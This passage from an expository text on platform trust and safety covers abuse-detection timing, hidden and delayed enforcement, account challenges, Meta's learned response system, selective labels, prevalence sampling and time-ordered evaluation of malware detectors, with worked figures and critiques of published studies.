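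Platforms sometimes choose to respond slowly. Meta's automated systems blocked an advertisement only when they rated it at least 95 per cent likely to be fraudulent, according to internal documents described in *Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. An advertisement rated 90 per cent likely to be fraudulent would therefore stay up. If the ratings are accurate, nine in ten such advertisements are frauds, and Meta's own rule prolongs their Attack phase. The entry puts the revenue from scams and banned goods at up to 10 per cent of Meta's annual total, so the company had a financial reason to be cautious about blocking. Abdullahi (2026), in *EU Says Meta Failed to Curb Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram*, reports that the EU has reached a preliminary finding against Meta and wants better checks on advertisers and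 easier reporting.

### The life of a phishing campaign

Better data on timing comes from outside social networks. For *Sunrise to Sunset* (2020), Oest, Zhang and colleagues worked with a large financial company that phishers often imitate. Many phishing pages load images or scripts from the real company's website, and some send victims to that website afterwards, so the company's logs recorded many visits to the fake pages. The researchers analysed traffic to 404,628 phishing addresses over the year to September 2019. They estimate that the method could detect about 39 per cent of the known phishing sites that imitated the company.

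The average campaign, measured from detection, went as follows:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 h 42 min before | First visit by somebody other than a victim, probably the attacker testing the page |
| 8 h 44 min before | First victim arrives |
| Detection | About 63 per cent of victims have already visited |
| 1 hour after | Browser warnings have cut the attack's relative effectiveness to 72 per cent |
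| 2 hours after | Relative effectiveness is down to 44 per cent |
| 7 hours after | Relative effectiveness is below 10 per cent |
| 12 h 26 min after | Last victim arrives |

In the Facebook cycle's terms, the Attack phase lasted nearly nine hours and the Detect phase up to seven more. Even instant browser warnings would have come too late for most victims, so earlier detection could have helped more than a faster response.

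These averages describe the typical campaign better than the typical victim's experience, because the largest tenth of attacks accounted for 89 per cent of victims. Some campaigns also stayed online for as long as nine months. A measure that stops the typical campaign an hour sooner may do little about the largest and longest ones.

The company also usually had time to secure an account after a victim had given away a password, if it knew who had visited the page. At least 7.4 per cent of the visitors it could identify later suffered a fraudulent transaction, on average 5.2 days after the visit, though some frauds took place within an hour. Oest and colleagues used their system to identify visitors and protect tens of thousands of accounts.

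### Features that are expensive to change

A conventional classifier uses whichever features predict best on past data. A defender who wants a long Mutate phase also has to consider how hard each feature is for an attacker to change. *Protecting the Graph* (Stein, 2011), a talk to security researchers, says "Domains & URLs are cheap. Text is cheaper!" IP addresses are harder to replace, and an account with real friends is harder still. Facebook later built its Deep Entity Classification system on the same principle.

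The feature that performs best on last week's data may be a poor choice if attackers can get around it quickly. Suppose a rule based on wording catches 95 per cent of an attack but the spammer can get around it in an hour, while a rule based on internet addresses catches 80 per cent and works for two weeks. If the platform needs eight hours to respond to each new version, the wording rule is effective for one hour in nine and stops about 11 per cent of the spam over time, compared with about 78 per cent for the address rule.

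### Hidden and delayed responses

An attacker who sees an error message knows at once that the Defense phase has ended. Facebook therefore hid some of its responses. A suspected phisher could still see the phishing messages in the account's outbox, but the intended victims could not see them. In *You Can't Just Turn the Crank*, a talk on fighting abuse with machine learning, Freeman (2018) listed how to stop adversaries from learning the classifiers as one of the field's main practical questions.

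Attackers look for hidden responses with what Stein and colleagues call canaries, which can be as simple as a second account used to check whether a message arrives. To keep its response hidden, the platform has to deliver the message only to the attacker's own accounts, so it must know which accounts those are. Attackers who sell something will also eventually notice that nobody is buying. Some responses are impossible to hide for long. If a site blocks a program that copies its data, the attacker will see that the data is missing, unless the site supplies false data instead.

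A platform can also delay its bans. Suppose a spammer tries twenty versions of a message from twenty accounts and the filter recognises nineteen. If the platform closes those nineteen accounts immediately, the spammer knows within minutes which version to send from every other account. If it closes them a week later, together with hundreds of others, the spammer cannot easily tell which message or behaviour led to the bans. Makers of online games have long banned cheats in waves for this reason. The account keeps working until the ban, so delay suits spam better than threats or stolen passwords, unless the platform also hides what the account sends.

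Both tactics harm users whom the classifier has misjudged. An ordinary user whose posts have become invisible may conclude that nobody is interested. Users who receive no notice do not appeal, so the platform loses its best chance of finding the mistake. When Facebook wrongly removed the Colombian cartoon, users appealed because they could see that it was gone. If the company had hidden the copies instead, few would have known to appeal. Such mistakes may not be rare, since about half of a fairly accurate classifier's alarms can be false when attacks are uncommon.

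The EU's Digital Services Act, a law of 2022, limits this kind of secrecy. Under Article 17, a service that stores users' content must give them a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when it restricts that content as illegal or against its rules. The duty covers removal, reduced visibility, loss of payments and suspension of the account. The statement has to reach the user no later than the date on which the restriction begins, so a platform cannot hide a post today and explain next month. It must include:

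- what the restriction is, and where and for how long it applies;
- the facts behind the decision;
- whether the platform used automated means to detect the content or to decide;
- the law or rule that the content broke;
- how the user can challenge the decision.

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, apart from small companies, to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and forbids them to leave the decision on a complaint entirely to a program. In July 2024 a court in Amsterdam found that X had broken the Act when it reduced the visibility of a Dutch user, Danny Mekić, without a proper explanation.

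The law does not require a platform to publish its thresholds or list the features it used. An attacker who receives a statement learns that the Defense phase is over, but not necessarily what to change.

Article 17 also exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content", so a platform may still hide its response to a spam campaign. But the platform must first decide what is spam, usually with the same classifier that might be wrong. A small shop whose announcements resemble spam could lose its audience without notice if the platform wrongly applies the exception. The shop would be entitled to a statement but could not easily discover that one was missing.

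### Challenges for suspected accounts

A platform that is unsure whether an account is fake can ask its user to pass a challenge. Kozlov, Yuen and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Changes to Fake Account Verification Systems*, describe how Facebook sends suspected fakes through a series of challenges, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs) or a code sent to a phone. They point out that on a platform with billions of users, even a detector with 99 per cent precision would wrongly flag hundreds of thousands of people a day. Challenges let most of these people back into their accounts.

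Attackers adapt to challenges too. Koobface, a malicious program that spread on Facebook from 2008, showed the CAPTCHA to the owner of the infected computer and warned that the machine would shut down unless they solved it. Many people did, so Koobface's success rate was comparable to that of humans.

Facebook therefore kept changing its challenges, and had to find out whether each change helped. The pass rate alone cannot show this, because if more accounts pass a redesigned challenge, it may have become easier for real people, for fakes or for both. Human experts can judge which accounts are real, but estimating the proportions of real and fake accounts to within 5 percentage points takes about 400 judgements per group, and this has to be done several times per experiment.

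Kozlov and colleagues replaced most of these judgements with a model called Post Authentication State (PAS). It works in four steps:

1. Facebook randomly divides suspected accounts between the old challenge and the new one.
2. Those that pass return to the site, and the researchers wait for a set number of days.
3. PAS sorts them into abusive, genuine and "empty", meaning that they have done too little to judge. It uses signs such as the number of friends and the time spent reading posts.
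4. If the new challenge looks better, experts check a sample before Facebook adopts it.

The labels only have to be good enough to compare two groups. Facebook's previous method found only 6 per cent of abusive accounts, and 86 per cent of the accounts it flagged were abusive. In November 2018, the production version of PAS, which Facebook retrained daily, found 61 per cent of abusive accounts, and 73 per cent of the accounts it flagged were abusive.

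PAS also became less precise over time. In an early version with fixed rules, precision for genuine accounts fell from 76 to 25 per cent in three months, partly because one important signal had lost its value. Daily retraining slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Between November 2018 and May 2019, the production model's precision for genuine accounts fell from 71 to 61 per cent. Attackers had no direct way to learn which signals PAS used, since it never triggered a response, but they may have been working harder to make their accounts look real for other reasons.

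Facebook ran more than 120 experiments with this method over about ten months, using 20,000 expert labels instead of an estimated 70,000. A faster version cut the waiting time by 81 per cent, but it recognised only 36 per cent of genuine accounts. After adopting a new challenge, Facebook kept some accounts on the old one for comparison, and this revealed three cases in which attackers had learned to get past the new challenge. Without the comparison, a rise in fake accounts could have had many other explanations.

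### Choosing among responses

Verification is one option between blocking an account and leaving it alone. Facebook already had several others in 2011, including a password reset and a short lesson for real users who annoyed strangers with friend requests. Hand-written rules usually determined which to use. *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Meta that learns from experience which response to use.

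Predictive Response Optimization (PRO) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from their results. For each account and each possible action, it predicts how much abuse will follow and how much ordinary activity the action will cost. In the simplest case, it chooses the action a with the lowest value of

abuse(a) + w · cost(a)

where both terms measure the change compared with doing nothing. The weight w is the number of spam posts the platform would tolerate to avoid blocking one genuine post. An invented example shows how it affects the choice:

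| Action | Change in spam posts | Genuine posts lost | Total at w = 5 | Total at w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Show a CAPTCHA | −80 | 0.5 | −77.5 | −70 |
| Disable the account | −100 | 4 | −80 | −20 |

At w = 5 the system disables the account, and at w = 20 it shows a CAPTCHA. A separate program uses the previous day's data to adjust the weights and keep total costs within a budget the company sets.

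PRO chooses actions using predictions drawn at random from their plausible ranges, so it sometimes passes over the action with the best average prediction to try one whose effects are still uncertain. Without these trials, its data would never show that a neglected response had become useful again. PRO retrains daily on the results.

Wilson and colleagues tested PRO against scraping, the automated copying of users' data. They took accounts that Meta's detectors had flagged with at least 90 per cent precision and divided them at random between PRO and the existing rules. The figures below cover the last two weeks of each test in 2023:

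| | Instagram | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts in each group | About 546,000 | About 495,000 |
| Scraping per account, existing rules | 16,700 | 3,540 |
| Scraping per account, PRO | 6,830 | 3,380 |
| Change in scraping | −59% | −4.5% |
| Change in days active | +1.4% | −0.4% (not significant) |

The scraping measure weights each request by the amount of personal information it returned. Much of the difference between the sites comes from the rules that PRO replaced. Instagram's rules either disabled an account or did nothing, while Facebook's already chose between disabling an account and sending it through a recovery procedure. The Instagram result therefore reflects both the benefit of learning and the benefit of having more responses to choose from. Facebook's 4.5 per cent is probably a better guide to what a platform with decent rules could expect from a first version.

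The tests are a weaker measure of harm to ordinary users. Up to about nine in ten of the accounts were automated, and "days active" included them, so an increase could partly mean that more scrapers kept their accounts. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with "power users", honest people whose heavy use looks automated. There are so few of them that treating them too harshly barely changes the overall figures, so the system is unlikely to correct the mistake. When there were signs of excessive enforcement on Instagram's mobile website, PRO could not take the affected users into account until the team noticed the problem and added a separate measure of activity there. Activity on the site then rose by 68 per cent, and scraping also fell.

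In spring 2023, the team in one of the case studies added a warning that users had to acknowledge before continuing. In a two-week test it reduced scraping by 15 per cent, and PRO chose it 13 per cent of the time. A month later that share had fallen to 4 per cent, because some scrapers had learned to get past the warning and resumed almost immediately. The Defense and Mutate phases of the attack cycle had together lasted a matter of weeks. PRO switched to other responses without waiting for an engineer to rewrite the rules, much as a reactive defender should in the theory of update speeds.

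### The pace in 2025 and 2026

Some parts of an attack now last only minutes. Google reported in a 2025 Chrome announcement that the average malicious site exists for less than 10 minutes. *INFERMAL* (2025) found that phishing domains stayed up for an average of 61 minutes when the researchers did nothing and 70 minutes when they complained to the companies that had registered the names. Complaining may have made no difference because those companies were already receiving lists of phishing sites from elsewhere.

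Other parts last for months. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) examined scam texts that phone users had forwarded to a reporting number. The domains in those texts had a median lifetime of 118 days, partly because scammers renew the names and use them again.

A phisher who replaces a page every ten minutes can still run one campaign for a week, so short-lived pages do not prove that campaigns have shrunk from the 21 hours Oest and colleagues measured to 10 minutes. The useful measure is how long the attacker can keep reaching victims with the same payload, which a count of short-lived pages does not provide. Rapid replacement makes lists of known bad pages less useful, because a page may be gone before it is listed. Google responded by running a language model on the user's device, where it can examine a page as the user opens it.

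*PhishLumos* (2025) describes a group of AI agents that start from one phishing address and write rules to find the rest of its campaign, including pages that have not yet appeared on a list. In the median case, the rules covered every known address. They also found 77,391 new ones, about 750 per campaign, and security scanners later flagged 80.5 per cent of these. The researchers regard the rest as well-hidden phishing, though some could be mistakes. If the method works in practice, a single detection can end the Attack phase for hundreds of pages.

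Generative AI has made it easier to vary what an attack looks like. Trust and safety workers interviewed for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) described attackers who work faster, on a larger scale and with less skill. In a romance scam, for example, a model can write the weeks of messages that a person once had to type. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of messaging scams that people had posted on Reddit, found that more than 95 per cent resembled others in meaning but not in sentence structure. Scams that depend on getting a reply rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became widely available. The timing is consistent with scammers using language models, but we cannot tell from it how many of the messages a model wrote.

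Defenders' own language models are well suited to detecting scams that share a meaning. In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (2026), such models identified 927 of 1,026 scams (90 per cent), including 99 per cent of fake delivery notices but only 73 per cent of fraudulent online shops. The total covers only scams, so it can't be used to calculate a false positive rate.

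On this evidence, generative AI has probably shortened the Mutate phase when attackers only need to rewrite text. It can also shorten the Detect phase, because defenders no longer have to collect thousands of examples before recognising a new scam. No study here measured how long the phases took before and after generative AI, so the net effect is unknown. Text was already the easiest thing for attackers to change in 2011. They still need accounts, phone numbers and a way to collect the money, and a language model helps less with those.

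### Monitoring for change

A platform can respond to a changed attack only after noticing the change. The simplest monitor compares this week's inputs with an earlier sample and raises an alarm if they differ too much. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, argue that such a monitor can miss a dangerous change in a small part of the data. Their system for toxic comments watches five things:

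- the overall mix of short letter sequences in the text;
- attacks on people's identity, such as their religion or ethnicity;
- the classifier's uncertainty;
- how toxic the classifier thinks the comments are;
- the share of all comments that are toxic but that the classifier misses.

If any of these rises past its threshold, the system updates the classifier on 800 recent labelled comments. It prioritises toxic comments that the classifier is likely to miss, and adds some harmless ones that the classifier is likely to flag and some that it classifies with low confidence.

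In one test, the researchers trained a classifier on early comments from the Civil Comments collection and applied it to comments from 2017. In another, they trained it on the Jigsaw collection and applied it to DynaHate, which contains hate speech that people wrote to expose classifiers' weaknesses. The overall text monitor raised no alarm in either test, with readings of 0.08 and 0.28 against a threshold of 0.30. On Civil Comments, the monitors for identity attacks and missed toxic comments both raised alarms. On DynaHate, which has no identity scores, every monitor based on the classifier's behaviour raised an alarm.

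The Civil Comments result supports the argument well, because the text had hardly changed overall while identity attacks had become more common. The DynaHate result depends on the threshold, since the simple monitor would have worked at 0.25.

The evidence for the update method is weaker:

| Test | Update | Toxic comments caught | Toxic comments missed, as a share of all comments |
|---|---|---|---|
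| Civil Comments | None | 84.5% | 7.7% |
| | 800 random comments, balanced by class | 85.0% | 5.0% |
| | 800 selected comments | 87.8% | 6.1% |
| DynaHate | None | 71.1% | 15.9% |
| | 800 random comments, balanced by class | 81.7% | 7.9% |
| | 800 selected comments | 85.2% | 8.1% |

Selected comments appear to give the best detection rate, while random ones leave fewer toxic comments undetected. Both cannot be true on the same test data, because

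share missed = (1 − detection rate) × share of comments that are toxic

For Civil Comments, the figures imply that half the comments were toxic when selected updating was tested, but only a third when random updating was tested. For DynaHate, the implied shares are 55 and 43 per cent. The two methods therefore seem to have been tested on different mixes of comments, so the table cannot show which is better.

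The comparison with no update is also weak, because Xin and colleagues used recent data to set a new decision threshold for each updated classifier but left the old classifier's threshold unchanged. Lowering a threshold catches more toxic comments even if the classifier has learned nothing new, but it also flags more harmless ones. On DynaHate, the reported accuracy implies that the share of harmless comments flagged rose from about 63 to 71 per cent. On Civil Comments it stayed at about 21 per cent, so the improvement there looks more genuine.

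The researchers had the correct label for every comment, so they could count the toxic ones that the classifier missed. For live use, they suggest using delayed reviews, disagreement between models or lists of high-risk words. A platform that reviews only what its classifier flags cannot directly measure the share of toxic comments that the classifier misses, because nobody has checked the comments it did not flag.

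## Labels the platform never gets

A filter either blocks a new post or publishes it. Once the post is public, people may see it, one of them may report it, and a reviewer may get to the report. The platform learns the post's true class only if someone judges it against the rules, and most posts never get that far:

| What happens to the post | What the platform learns about its true class |
|---|---|
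| The filter blocks it before anyone sees it | Nothing, unless the author appeals |
| People see it but do not report it | Nothing certain, since they may have liked it or not known the rule |
| Someone reports it but no reviewer gets to it | Only that one person objected |
| A reviewer judges it | A label, which may be wrong |

These losses multiply. If the filter misses 1,000 violating posts, users report one in ten, and reviewers get to half of the reports, only 50 posts receive a label. Those 50 are also unrepresentative, because people who were looking for a banned video will not report it, and the victim of a scam may not yet know about it.

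Researchers call labels selective when they exist only for some cases because earlier decisions determined which cases anyone checked. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of an employer that sees job performance only for the candidates it hires.

Which labels are missing depends on the business. A payment company cannot be sure that a transaction it blocked was fraudulent, but it usually learns about fraud it let through when the cardholder complains. Insurers have the opposite gap because they observe fraud only in the claims they investigate, as *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) points out. A fraudulent claim that they pay without investigating therefore looks like an honest one. A platform has both gaps, since it doesn't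 know which blocked posts were harmless or which published posts break the rules.

### Training on the filter's own decisions

When the platform retrains its classifier, the easiest way to handle missing labels is to count every blocked post as violating and every published post as allowed, unless a reviewer has decided otherwise.

Suppose advertisers start to cover banned pictures with stripes, which the filter does not recognise. A thousand striped pictures get through, and reviewers label 50 of them as violating. The other 950 enter the training data as allowed, so the next classifier learns that 95 per cent of striped pictures are harmless. The platform could leave out unreviewed posts, but the classifier would then have to extrapolate from the kinds of post that reviewers saw to the kinds they did not. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns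 that such extrapolation may be wrong.

Mistaken blocks persist in much the same way. If a filter blocks harmless posts because they contain a certain slang word, nobody sees the posts, so no evidence of the mistake appears, and the next training set labels them as violations. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes this problem in fraud detection, where later models learn from earlier models' false positives as if they were confirmed fraud. The paper's main concern is fairness. A company may adjust its thresholds until old and young customers appear to have equal false alarm rates, but if it measures those rates with these labels, the real rates may still differ.

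The filter will also look better than it is. If every blocked post counts as violating, measured precision is 100 per cent by definition.

### Letting some cases through

One remedy is a holdout, a small random group of cases for which the platform suppresses its usual response. Stein and colleagues had built holdouts into Facebook's system by 2011. The classifier might label a friend request as unwanted, but Facebook would deliver it anyway if it fell in the holdout group. Engineers could then check how many of these requests the recipients rejected.

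In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, Manapat recommends adding randomness to the fraud system at Stripe, a payment company, so that engineers can evaluate the current model correctly and train the next one on unbiased data. According to *Challenging Gradient Boosted Decision Trees with Tabular Transformers for Fraud Detection* (2024), the travel site Booking.com fine-tunes its models on a control group that its fraud filter has not affected.

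The chance of release can vary from case to case. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) suggests accepting doubtful transactions more often when the expected loss is small or the model's prediction is uncertain. The insurance paper applies a similar idea to investigations. The company usually investigates the most suspicious claims, but also a few of the least suspicious. With either approach, the company must record the probabilities it used so it can correct for them later.

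Holdouts expose users to abuse. If 88 per cent of blocked posts do break the rules, a 1 per cent holdout from 10,000 blocked posts shows users about 88 violating posts to find 12 mistakes. Attackers can also benefit. If the platform makes a new random choice for every post, a spammer who sends a blocked advertisement 1,000 times will get about ten copies through. If it chooses by account instead, a few spammers will get everything through, although they may wrongly conclude that their latest trick has beaten the filter.

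A holdout is most useful when later events reveal the true class, as when a recipient rejects a friend request or a cardholder disputes a payment. Releasing a post that might be hate speech may reveal nothing, because readers may not react. A reviewer would still have to judge the post, and could have done so without anyone else seeing it.

Some content is too harmful to release for measurement. Distributing images of child sexual abuse is a crime, and each new viewer adds to the harm to the child. In the last quarter of 2025, Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent NCMEC more than 2 million reports about shared photos and videos of this kind, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). At that scale, exempting 1 per cent from a filter to test it would leave around 20,000 cases in circulation. A single release of an intimate picture published without consent, or of a link to a phishing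 page, can also do lasting harm to someone who never agreed to be part of an experiment. The platform has to keep all such material blocked and have reviewers check a random sample of it.

### Random samples for reviewers

Suppose a filter blocks 10,000 posts and reviewers check 100 of them, chosen at random. They find that 12 were allowed. The best estimate is that the filter wrongly blocked 12 per cent of the 10,000, or about 1,200 posts. Another random hundred would have given a somewhat different answer, and the usual formula for a 95 per cent interval,

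0.12 ± 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 100),

gives a range of roughly 560 to 1,840 posts. The filter's precision is therefore probably between 82 and 94 per cent, which is useful to know after only 100 reviews.

Missed violations are much harder to count. Suppose the same filter left 10 million posts unflagged. Reviewers check 5,000 of these at random and find five violations. That is one in a thousand, so the filter missed about 10,000. With only five violations, the formula above is unreliable, but an exact calculation gives a range of roughly 3,200 to 23,300.

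If the filter correctly blocked 8,800 posts and missed 10,000, its detection rate is 47 per cent. Allowing only for uncertainty about the number of missed posts, the rate could be anywhere from 27 to 73 per cent. Reviewers did fifty times as much work on the second sample as on the first, but got a much less precise estimate. To estimate the number of missed posts to within 20 per cent, they would need to check a sample of about 96,000 posts.

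Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly condemn one harmless post in 1,000, they would condemn about five in a sample of 5,000 such posts. All five apparent violations could be errors, and the filter might have missed almost nothing.

A correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests applies here too. If reviewers recognise a fraction r of violating posts and wrongly condemn a fraction f of allowed ones, then

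true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

With a measured share of 0.1 per cent, r = 0.9 and f = 0.0005, the true share is 0.056 per cent, so the filter missed about 5,600 posts instead of 10,000. But f is hard to measure when it is this small. To be reasonably sure it is below one in 10,000, experts would have to recheck about 30,000 allowed posts and find no wrong decisions.

Having a second person review the five posts is cheaper. According to Meta's *Prevalence*, a description of the company's sampling method, two people may review the same sample, with a third to settle any disagreement. If their errors were independent, two reviewers would both wrongly label only one allowed post in a million as violating. In practice, the same post may well confuse both reviewers.

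*Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) considers how a company such as Reddit could report its detection rate under the EU law. Simple random sampling could be disproportionately burdensome, so the paper proposes stratified sampling, which divides posts into groups and checks more of them where violations are more likely. It also finds that the law's wording allows several ways of reporting the rate.

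### Weighting each label

A sample that deliberately over-represents suspicious posts will contain a higher share of violations than the full set of posts. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by multiplying each label by one over the chance that the platform would collect it. A reviewed post that had a 1 in 10 chance of review counts as ten posts.

Suppose the platform divides its 10 million unflagged posts by the classifier's score:

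| | Higher scores | Lower scores |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 100,000 | 9,900,000 |
| Chance of review | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Posts reviewed | 10,000 | 9,900 |
| Violations found | 300 | 2 |
| Weight of each label | 10 | 1,000 |
| Estimated violations | 3,000 | 2,000 |

The weighted estimate is 5,000 missed violations. Without weights, extrapolating from the 302 violations among 19,900 reviewed posts would give about 152,000. But two posts account for 40 per cent of the weighted estimate, and one wrong label in the lower group would change it by 1,000.

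Pinterest has used this method every day for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the company estimates prevalence, here the share of views that went to violating content:

prevalence = Σ (views × label) / Σ views

The label is 1 for a violating item and 0 otherwise. The chance that an item enters the sample depends on its number of views and on the risk score from Pinterest's existing classifiers, with a small constant added so that even an item with a score near zero can be selected. The estimate divides each item's terms by that chance. Violating items were 6 to 11 times as common in this sample as in one selected by views alone. If the classifiers become less accurate, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased.

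A language model labels the sampled items, and people check a random subset of its answers. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, Dobi and colleagues can typically detect a change of 5 to 6.5 per cent between two weekly averages. More labels would not always help, because in many policy areas most of the daily variation comes from inconsistent labelling and changes in what people post.

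Pinterest reports that the model's accuracy was within about 3.2 per cent of human reviewers' on test sets that experts had labelled. Estimates for rare violations could still be far off, because even a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent could double the measured prevalence. The company describes Rogan and Gladen's correction but prefers to monitor the model's error rates without adjusting the main figure. It keeps its absolute prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how much the correction would change them.

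Weighting fails for cases that had no chance of selection. *Virtual Control Group* (2022) tested ways to estimate fraud among blocked payments without a real holdout, using 284,807 card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. Inverse-probability weighting did badly, probably because the simulated policy always acted on the 100 highest-scoring transactions and so left no comparable ones alone.

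The platform must also know each case's chance of being selected for review. A reviewer who picks cases from a queue may respond to something the data do not record, such as the tone of a complaint. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the same problem with judges who know more about a case than the recorded data show. Without further assumptions, the paper can determine only a range for some of its quantities of interest. An exact answer requires selection to depend only on recorded information and every kind of case to have a real chance of being selected.

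If a platform assigns cases at random to strict and lenient reviewers, some cases that would have gone unlabelled under one will get a label under the other. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) examines what these differences between reviewers can reveal about the missing labels. User reports are much harder to weight, because nobody knows the chance that a particular viewer will report a particular post. At Pinterest, prevalence is only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports.

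### Published prevalence

Meta also measures prevalence by views. It samples views on Facebook and Instagram, has reviewers label the whole of each post, and calculates the share of views that showed a violation. For some rules it samples more heavily where violations are more likely, such as in Groups. Meta reports the results with a 95 per cent range, or gives only an upper limit if a violation is too rare to measure.

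Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) covers the first half of the year and singles out these changes:

| Share of views | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |

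Meta attributes the increase in violent content to real-world events and the fall in nudity to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. But it had announced in March that its next reports would also use AI to help measure prevalence, so part of the fall could come from the new way of measuring.

Changes in labelling have moved the figures before. The measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.09–0.11 per cent in late 2025. Meta attributed the rise to better training and procedures for reviewers. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) gives a similar explanation for a rise in violent content on Facebook.

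The measurement also leaves out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct. A phishing campaign that spreads through private messages could therefore grow without affecting published prevalence.

YouTube publishes a similar measure, the Violative View Rate. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, it fell from 0.63–0.72 per cent in the last quarter of 2017 to 0.08–0.09 per cent in the last quarter of 2024. The rate excludes spam and livestreams, and its 95 per cent confidence interval does not account for reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers wrongly marked one allowed video in 2,500 as a violation, those errors would make up about half of the 2024 rate. Rule changes can also affect the rate, and YouTube reports that stricter rules on gambling content in 2025 raised it slightly.

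Prevalence covers violations that the filter missed. For mistaken enforcement, Meta now publishes precision, which averaged around 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so about one enforcement action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. In March, Meta had reported wrongly removing less than 0.1 per cent of everything people posted in a quarter. Both figures can be true because most posts are harmless and Meta never acts on them. With hundreds of billions of posts a quarter, 0.1 per cent would be hundreds of millions.

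### Labels that arrive late

Other labels arrive, but too late for the next round of training. A cardholder may notice a fraudulent payment only when the monthly statement comes. *ADAPT* (2025) explains that malware labels are late partly because automated analysis cannot keep up with the number of new files. An industry report from 2014 found that antivirus programs had detected 66 per cent of malware within a day, 72 per cent within a week and 93 per cent within a month. Using those results to label a training set after one day would have marked about a third of the malware as harmless.

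*ADAPT* trains the classifier on pseudo-labels, which are its own answers on new data, until better labels arrive. This may work while malware changes gradually, but a classifier that misses a new kind of attack can also give it the wrong pseudo-label. In 2012 Guido Schwenk and co-authors found that a detector of malicious JavaScript was unworkable when repeatedly retrained on its own output.

Late labels also distort tests. A researcher who tests a detector on files from two years ago will normally use today's labels, which did not exist when the detector would have needed them. In *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015) measured how much difference this makes, using 1.1 million programs submitted between January 2012 and June 2014 to VirusTotal, a website that runs dozens of antivirus products on each file. For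 the final labels, they had doubtful files rescanned at least eight months after that period ended and counted a file as malware if at least four products flagged it.

They trained a first model on the data from 2012, then retrained it every week and tested it on the following week's files. In the strictest version of the test, the model could learn only from labels that existed at the time, a condition they call temporal label consistency. They compared this with two more common methods:

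| Files used for training | Labels used for training | Detection at 0.5% false positives | Detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection from the whole period | Final | 92% | 92% |
| Only earlier files | Final | 91% | 92% |
| Only earlier files | Final label revealed after one week | – | 84% |
| Only earlier files | Final label revealed after four weeks | – | 80% |
| Only earlier files | Only labels known at the time | 72% | 76% |

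Ordering the files by time, as careful researchers already did, made almost no difference. Nearly all the inflation came from the labels. Once a new kind of malware has a correct label, a classifier can easily recognise its variants, but in real use somebody first has to discover that the original is malicious. The figures for one and four weeks are probably optimistic too, because some malware goes undetected for much longer. Miller and colleagues also found that an average of 80 simulated expert reviews a day could recover most of the lost detection.

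A platform makes the same mistake if it tests its spam filter on last month's posts with today's labels, which include reports and appeals that came in later. To avoid this, it has to record when it received each label, as well as the label itself.

### Testing in order of time

Miller and colleagues retrained their detector every week. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) tested detectors that stayed unchanged for two years. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10 per cent of them malware, roughly in line with estimates for real app stores. They trained detectors on the 2014 apps and tested them on those from 2015 and 2016.

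Their measure was the F1 score, which combines precision P and detection rate R as 2PR/(P + R) and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. Published scores for such detectors went as high as 0.99. Two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, did much worse under realistic conditions:

| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, 90% malware | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Random split, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
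| Train on 2014, test on 2015–16, 90% malware | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015–16, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |

When 90 per cent of the apps are malware, a program that flagged every app would score 0.95, since its precision would be 0.9 and its detection rate 1. The detectors seem to age very little on this test, but DREBIN's score of 0.94 is no better than flagging everything. With 10 per cent malware, flagging everything would score only 0.18, so the test can distinguish a good detector from a useless one.

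Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules for a fair test:

- Every training app must be older than every test app.
- The malware and the harmless apps in each test period must come from the same dates. If the malware is older, a classifier can score well by recognising old software.
- The test data must contain a realistic share of malware.

They also propose a measure called area under time (AUT), which summarises how a detector performs as it ages. If f(k) is its score in test month k and there are N months, then

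AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2, summed over k = 1 to N − 1

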